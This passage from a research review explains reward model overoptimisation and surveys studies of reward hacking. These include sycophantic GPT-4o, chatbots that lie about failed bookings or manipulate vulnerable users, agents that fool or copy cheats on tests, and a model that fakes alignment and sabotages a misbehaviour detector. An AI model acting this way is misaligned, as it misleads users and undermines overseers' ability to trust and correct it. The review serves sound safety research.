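For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M for this proxy. When the labels had no noise, √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. This is strong evidence that returns to extra comparisons diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

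Each prompt in these datasets had 300 comparisons, so a larger dataset always covered more prompts. The results don't show whether spreading 300,000 comparisons over many more prompts would have helped more. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

### When quality levels off

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a KL penalty, and gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. They used small Qwen and Llama models as both policies and proxies, and averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models to get the gold reward. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. In every run, gold reward ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

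They measured what share of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. If proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and gold reward by 1.2, for instance, that share is 40%. They also asked the policies ordinary factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
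|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confidently stated details, and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer. After training on the Llama proxy, the Llama policy got 2% of the factual questions right, down from 35%. The flat curve of average gold reward did not reflect this drop, because the average came from general prompts that rarely included such questions.

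Whether quality falls, and how far, also depends on the optimisation method and on where the proxy is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs, in which one proxy overrates rare, bad outputs. When optimisation can change every output's probability freely, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. A more restricted method, which can adjust only one parameter within a limit, does not get far enough to exploit the rare outputs, and the true reward ends at 0.60. If the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, the restricted method can exploit the error too, and the true reward falls to 0.04.

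### Counselling and story writing

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues ran a larger experiment that was closer to current practice. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply and writing a short story. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences.

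External benchmarks stood in for true quality. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores stories out of 100. The reward-model scores below are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Task | Training reward | Reward-model score | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
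| Counselling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then declined. This training produced the "Okay" replies and "galactic" stories described at the start. By the end, more than 90% of the counselling replies had at least one of 20 faults that Baldo and colleagues catalogued, such as asking several questions at once or lecturing the patient on how a technique works. The average reply had more than four of these faults.

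The repetition also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model did not score this reasoning. The share of story-writing runs whose reasoning named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

About half of the decline in counselling scores came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. That rating fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

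The penalties in the table came from a method that looks for new faults during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their reward-model scores. It looks for recurring faults in the high-scoring responses and writes rules that describe them. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current rules, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The method drops a rule when no response in a step matches it.

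Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. The method cannot prevent a fault that has not yet appeared, so the share of replies opening with "Okay" at first grew just as it had without penalties. The habit was penalised only once a rule explicitly covered it.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline by letting the policy hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could take repetition into account. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

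They then retrained the counselling reward model, adding 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons. Each new pair contained a high-scoring response free of the known faults and a response with at least one of them. The model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model avoided most of the old faults but developed others, and its benchmark score again peaked and then declined. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already warned that accuracy alone may not reveal overoptimisation.

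This experiment repaired the reward model only once, using a list of known faults. Repeated retraining on new judgements can do better. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward. On the illustrative reinforcement learning curve at 20 nats, two rounds would add 0.62 and four 1.24.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, using a gold model to label each new policy's responses. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after about three rounds. Combining the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. The policy was small, at 410 million parameters, and human labels would have cost far more than the gold model's.

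### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls as optimisation increases. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

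For all three methods, the share of comparisons won rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint on divergence was weak, the best results often came a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the gold reward.

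The cause partly differs from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO treats the policy as its own reward model, in which a response's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it. The comparisons constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, equally likely at the start. In the data, A and B each beat the other once, and C is never compared. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives A and B half the time each minimises it, but so does one that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model might also misjudge C, but the policy would at least receive a score for it during training.

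The same gap allows the preferred and rejected responses to become less likely together, which researchers call likelihood displacement. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the loss falls because the preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implied reward, which does not fully account for these responses.

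Some displacement is normal, since engineers usually start DPO from a model trained to imitate the preferred responses, and almost any change to that model makes those responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and got worse only later. The implied reward's accuracy at classifying comparisons was a weak predictor of which policies would write good summaries.

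### What a stand-in for people can show

Most of these curves depend on a model's judgement of quality, and the choice of model can change the result. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of preferences for training and evaluation. With human annotators, the share of comparisons the trained models won rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The same happened with a pool of 13 simulated annotators when 25% of their training labels were flipped at random. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, the share did not fall.

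GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other (65% and 66%), though its judgements varied much less than theirs. A developer who used GPT-4 in place of people would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer, and that choosing the best of 1,024 responses was much better than reinforcement learning. But people preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to a reference model's 55% of the time, and the best-of-1,024 answers 51% of the time.

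The researchers suspect that human inconsistency makes the reward model less accurate and so easier to exploit. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because gold reward still fell when Gao and colleagues used a gold model that labelled every comparison without noise. Their proxy models were much smaller than the gold model they imitated.

Gold models also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

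| Responses sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gives the tornado, a bad answer, a higher score than the sponge, the right answer. The gold model detects this error, but it makes one of its own by scoring the pothole above the sponge. Averaging over many prompts smooths out isolated errors like this, but not a consistent bias towards the wrong thing.

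Checking one model's scores against another's gives only limited assurance. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed on 91% of test pairs, and judges from other model families agreed with the combined gold reward on 85% to 87%. Baldo and colleagues had used the same language model to write penalties and to score MindEval, so they had two other models rescore the conversations. Both sets of scores showed the same decline without penalties and a similar or larger benefit with them. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but the results could still reflect a bias that language models share, especially as the largest benefit was on the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, which many of the penalties directly target.

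A falling gold curve is good evidence that a policy is exploiting the difference between the proxy and its source of labels, but a rising or flat curve is weaker evidence of safety because that source may itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, as when evaluators approved of the robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball. If a gold model had learned from those evaluators, its score would have kept rising as the hand got better at appearing to hold the ball.

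## Reward hacking in deployed assistants and agents

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

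OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the earlier examples with honesty and kindness, changing only the weights on the signals can reverse which of two replies scores higher.

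Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

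OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when trials with users look good, and planned early trials with volunteers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a training run that left out only the user ratings, so it is unclear how much each training change contributed to the sycophancy.

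A faulty reward may favour behaviour like this wherever it appears, so that training teaches it directly. Or the reward may favour it in one setting, and the policy may carry it into others where it earned no reward. The first explanation is enough for GPT-4o's flattery, since users could rate replies in any kind of conversation.

### A habit that spread beyond its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later, OpenAI found that mentions of these creatures were especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

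OpenAI compared training outputs that contained creature words, such as "goblin", with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet as creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The faulty reward explains the creature words in Nerdy replies, but the policy must have generalised in some way for them to increase in other replies.

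Mentions of goblins and gremlins could also spread through training data, because engineers reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI found many such mentions among the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the spread came from reused examples and how much from generalisation during reinforcement learning.

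OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. A habit such as agreeing slightly too readily could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than goblins, which are easy to count.

### More approval without more accuracy

Controlled experiments can show more directly what training on approval does. Two from 2024 used models far weaker than current assistants, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

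*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

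They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which answers came from the trained models.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
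|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. When the trained question-answering models gave wrong answers, their arguments contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read and that often passed the judges' tests despite being wrong.

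When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the main cause. Training could have this effect without producing any intention to deceive, and the study gives little evidence of one. A detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on these models, but it could have missed a different kind of intention. The time limits also matter, since judges with an hour for each passage would presumably catch more errors.

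Training on user approval can also teach a chatbot to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a user's booking failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it learned to encourage them.

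In a more realistic version of the experiment, some simulated users were vulnerable and rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them. If each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of reply they favour, giving everyone sound advice gets 98% of the possible approval, encouraging everyone gets 2%, and matching the reply to the user gets 100%.

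Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original, and most users would have noticed nothing wrong. The policy behaved well wherever good behaviour earned approval, which is evidence against a general tendency to flatter. However, the simulated profiles made vulnerable users easy to identify by implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real conversations may give weaker clues.

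### Agents scored by automatic checks

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests, rather than for pleasing a human judge, can still raise its score without doing the task, for example by interfering with the tests or writing code that recognises them.

In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had hacked rewards during its evaluations. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's scenarios, along with others about chess and about shutting a model down, and found results consistent with METR's. Among five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, o3 hacked by far the most, and often did so even when told not to, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. But the full training of these models is not public, so the tests can't show whether earlier rewards directly favoured such behaviour.

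Researchers can answer that question for models they train themselves. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks, using rewards from a checker that a program could fool. A stricter checker measured real success but had no influence on training. When the prompt described the available tricks, the share of programs that passed the weak checker rose, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. The weak checker rewarded every successful hack, so a faulty reward is enough to explain these results.

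In a second version, the models had learned about the testing software from documents instead of the prompt. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, two of the models hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks, and the other two hid or disguised about 30%.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used simple grid games with a visible reward for the agent and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. They first tested four existing models without further training, using prompts that explained neither the goal nor the rewards. In a game with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. It took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so it may have misread the hazard rather than exploited the supervisor's absence.

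Good scores were just as hard to interpret. One Qwen model did very well in a game that tests whether models accept interruption, but only because it misidentified the tile that switched it off as an item to collect. Another Qwen model scored −9 on the hidden measure in a racing game, and 22 after Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. The maximum is about 45, so the instruction removed more than half of the shortfall. They emphasise that a different Qwen model scored 48 without any explanation, but this mainly shows that some models are better than others at inferring the goal.

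The training experiments are more informative about reward hacking. When smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained directly on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden score widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before discovering a safer one. Larger models and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

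Laws and regulations, like rewards, set measurable conditions that capture only part of their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments from such rules. For 32 of the environments, they took real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed and removed the corrections. They rewarded a language model for plans that achieved better outcomes while complying with the rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule to close it and continued training.

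The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them, and 90.85% of the strategies it produced matched a real one. The same model without this training rediscovered 53.75% when many plans were sampled from it, so it already had most of the ability. The historical cases came from news reports, forums and policy documents, some of which may have been in the model's pretraining data.

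An AI model judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with people on 93 of 100 test pairs. In another check, the trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it was exploiting the rules more than the simulator's quirks. In these environments, as in the grid games, the researchers deliberately created the gap between the reward and its purpose. The results show how readily models learn to exploit such gaps during training, but not how common the gaps are in the rewards that companies use.

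### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic and Redwood Research examined whether a policy that learns to fool tests also becomes less trustworthy in general. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the main results of a study in which researchers taught a model about reward hacks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. When the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. Asked to work on the code for the study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour.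 Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The coding reward did not score any of this other behaviour, so a faulty reward can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also changed the training prompt to say that hacking was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The spread of misbehaviour therefore depended on how the training presented the hacking, as well as on which actions earned reward.

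Other teams have found much weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models hacked consistently when the prompt described the hacks, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague. Two training runs of the same small model, differing only in random seed, produced models that did this 65% and 39% of the time. Most other tests gave far lower rates, and some comparison models with no opportunity to hack also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

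In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to hack and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings. On Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, they scored close to zero, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Even telling the models during training that hacking was "terrible and evil" did not make the misbehaviour spread.

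Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned useful tricks and only a slight general inclination to use them. In new settings, the models often tried one exploit and then gave up, which is evidence against a strong drive for reward. Both models can become broadly misaligned when researchers train them on examples of bad behaviour, so they are not immune. One possible explanation is that the documents in the earlier studies taught models to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

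In September 2026, Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* examined whether developers could act before training begins to prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B became broadly misaligned when it learned to hack on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, but inoculation prompting prevented this. Jose and Stastny then trained another copy of the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses.

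The documents seemed to work, since the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the model that had not been given them. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the other model's five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of its runs getting all four of the highest scores would be 1 in 126.

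The two models hacked under the same reward, which again points to what the policy generalised from its training. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. When documents linked hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to hack adopted those opinions, so documents could also create new associations. A model's stated beliefs about hacking were therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from hacking.

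These experiments show that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour in some models under some training conditions, but not that it usually does. Thezvi also quotes a critic, Oliver Habryka, who points out that developers can't call hacking acceptable when the task is crucial.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems that each contained a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

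Many of the agents worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
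| Teammate's cheat in the record, labelled accepted | 94% |
| Teammate's cheat labelled accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| Teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents' weights never changed, so no reward was training them to cheat during the experiments. Vaid considers two explanations, and the evidence supports a role for both. The agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, which fits the large effect of the labels and of the single sentence about acceptance. The record may also have shown them a method that worked, which fits their copying of rejected cheats.

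The habit depended mostly on what was in the conversation, unlike the lasting changes that training produces. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

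Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave models code from agents that had learned to hack in training. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell to 18.6% when the hacks in the examples simply cut the tests short instead of resembling ordinary testing code. Neither study therefore supports a general ranking of companies' models.

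On difficult tasks, some chains of agents kept passing on hacks after the original hacker left. In one chain, the hacks became more common and their justifications more persuasive. Vaid leaves open whether hacks would cause lasting misalignment if developers trained later models on a team's accepted work. Goblins appeared in GPT-5.5's training examples, which shows that a habit can enter a later model's data before anyone finds its cause.

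## Ways to limit the damage and what each costs

A developer who suspects a reward is flawed can optimise it less, treat it more cautiously, correct it or score responses another way. Each option leaves some errors in place and needs something the developer may not have, such as a good starting policy or labellers who notice the fault.

### Optimising less

The KL penalty and early stopping are the remedies that require the least extra work. To test whether the penalty achieves anything that early stopping does not, Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several strengths. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. On the illustrative reinforcement learning curve given earlier, the gold reward at 9 nats is 0.84, whether a penalty holds the policy there or training without a penalty stops there.

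The penalised policies reached a higher proxy reward at the same distance but not a higher gold reward, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Either way, someone has to decide how far to optimise, which requires a measure of quality more reliable than the reward itself. A KL penalty also discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

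Another weakness appears when a system takes many actions in a row. The usual penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the starting policy's in each situation, but small differences in choices can add up to very different situations. Suppose an insulin pump repeatedly chooses between a smaller dose, which raises blood glucose by one unit, and a larger dose, which lowers it by one unit. The starting policy picks each half the time. A policy trained to save money picks the smaller dose 55% of the time, which is a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, glucose is 100 units higher on average, a level the starting policy would reach less than once in a thousand runs.

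Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy encounters each state and takes each action there, which researchers call its occupancy measure. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. To calculate it, take how many times as common each state and action has become, average that figure over the trained policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they proved that

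true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. They also proved that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

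The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that used to be very rare much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the share of some wildly overrated responses from 1 in 100 million to 1%. The KL divergence of that change is 0.13 nats, while the χ² divergence is about 10,000.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs in four of the environments described earlier.

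| Environment | Starting policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

For insulin dosing, the new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while the ordinary penalty achieved none. For pandemic policy, the new penalty achieved only 11%. Each penalty was set to the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have. However, the new penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths.

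Occupancy is harder to penalise than action choices because no formula gives it directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For a chatbot scored on single replies, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only switching from KL to χ² could help. The switch raised the gold reward from 16.8 to 16.9, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

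### Asking several reward models

A penalty on distance applies equally to new kinds of reply that are good and to those that the reward model merely overrates. If several reward models disagree about a reply, at least one must be wrong, and engineers can train the policy to avoid that reply. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In the simplest version, engineers train several copies on the same comparisons with different random seeds.

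They then have to combine the scores. The mean is the obvious choice, and two more cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score three replies:

| Reply | Deserved score | Scores given | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 2 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Full of jargon | 1 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
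| Cites an invented source | 0 | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks the jargon reply above the plain answer because one model greatly overrates the jargon, while both cautious rules rank the plain answer higher. But all three models overrate the reply with the invented source by about the same amount, so every rule ranks that reply first.

Early results were encouraging. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested five small reward models trained on labels of which a quarter were deliberately wrong, with the results scored by a much larger gold model. When the researchers chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the mean led to overoptimisation but neither cautious rule did. The final gold rewards under all three rules were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model.

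In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Every label in that experiment came from one gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models made from different language models picked different responses more than half the time.

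Reward models need a common baseline before the lowest of their scores can be used. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for each prompt, so one model might score every reply to a prompt five points below the others and always supply the lowest score. One solution is to add a small training term that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

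The ensembles of reward models helped, and they helped more when their members were built on different base models. In a summarising task, a larger reward model preferred responses picked by a single reward model to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models built on the same base model and 90% with five built on different ones. Using different base models is expensive because it requires training several language models from scratch.

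Some faults survived in every ensemble. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies in the helpfulness data used a list format, but roughly half of the policy's replies did after training on an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy rewarded for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models make the same errors because they all extrapolate in the same way to replies unlike their training data.

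*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that an error shared by every judge cannot be detected from their scores alone. If three judges all give a reply 4, it may deserve 4, or it may deserve 1 and all three scores may be 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is any measure of disagreement calculated from them.

Partly shared errors also limit what extra judges can add. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of J judges has an error variance of

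1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. Averaging the nine leaves 46% of a single judge's variance, about what 2.2 independent judges would leave. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would only match about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 test items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one such item.

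*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the trained policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, training converges just as reliably on the policy that is optimal for their biased average.

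In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for convincing AI evaluators that its answers to school mathematics problems were right. With several evaluators instead of one, the reward rose more smoothly, but late in training it still kept rising while accuracy fell.

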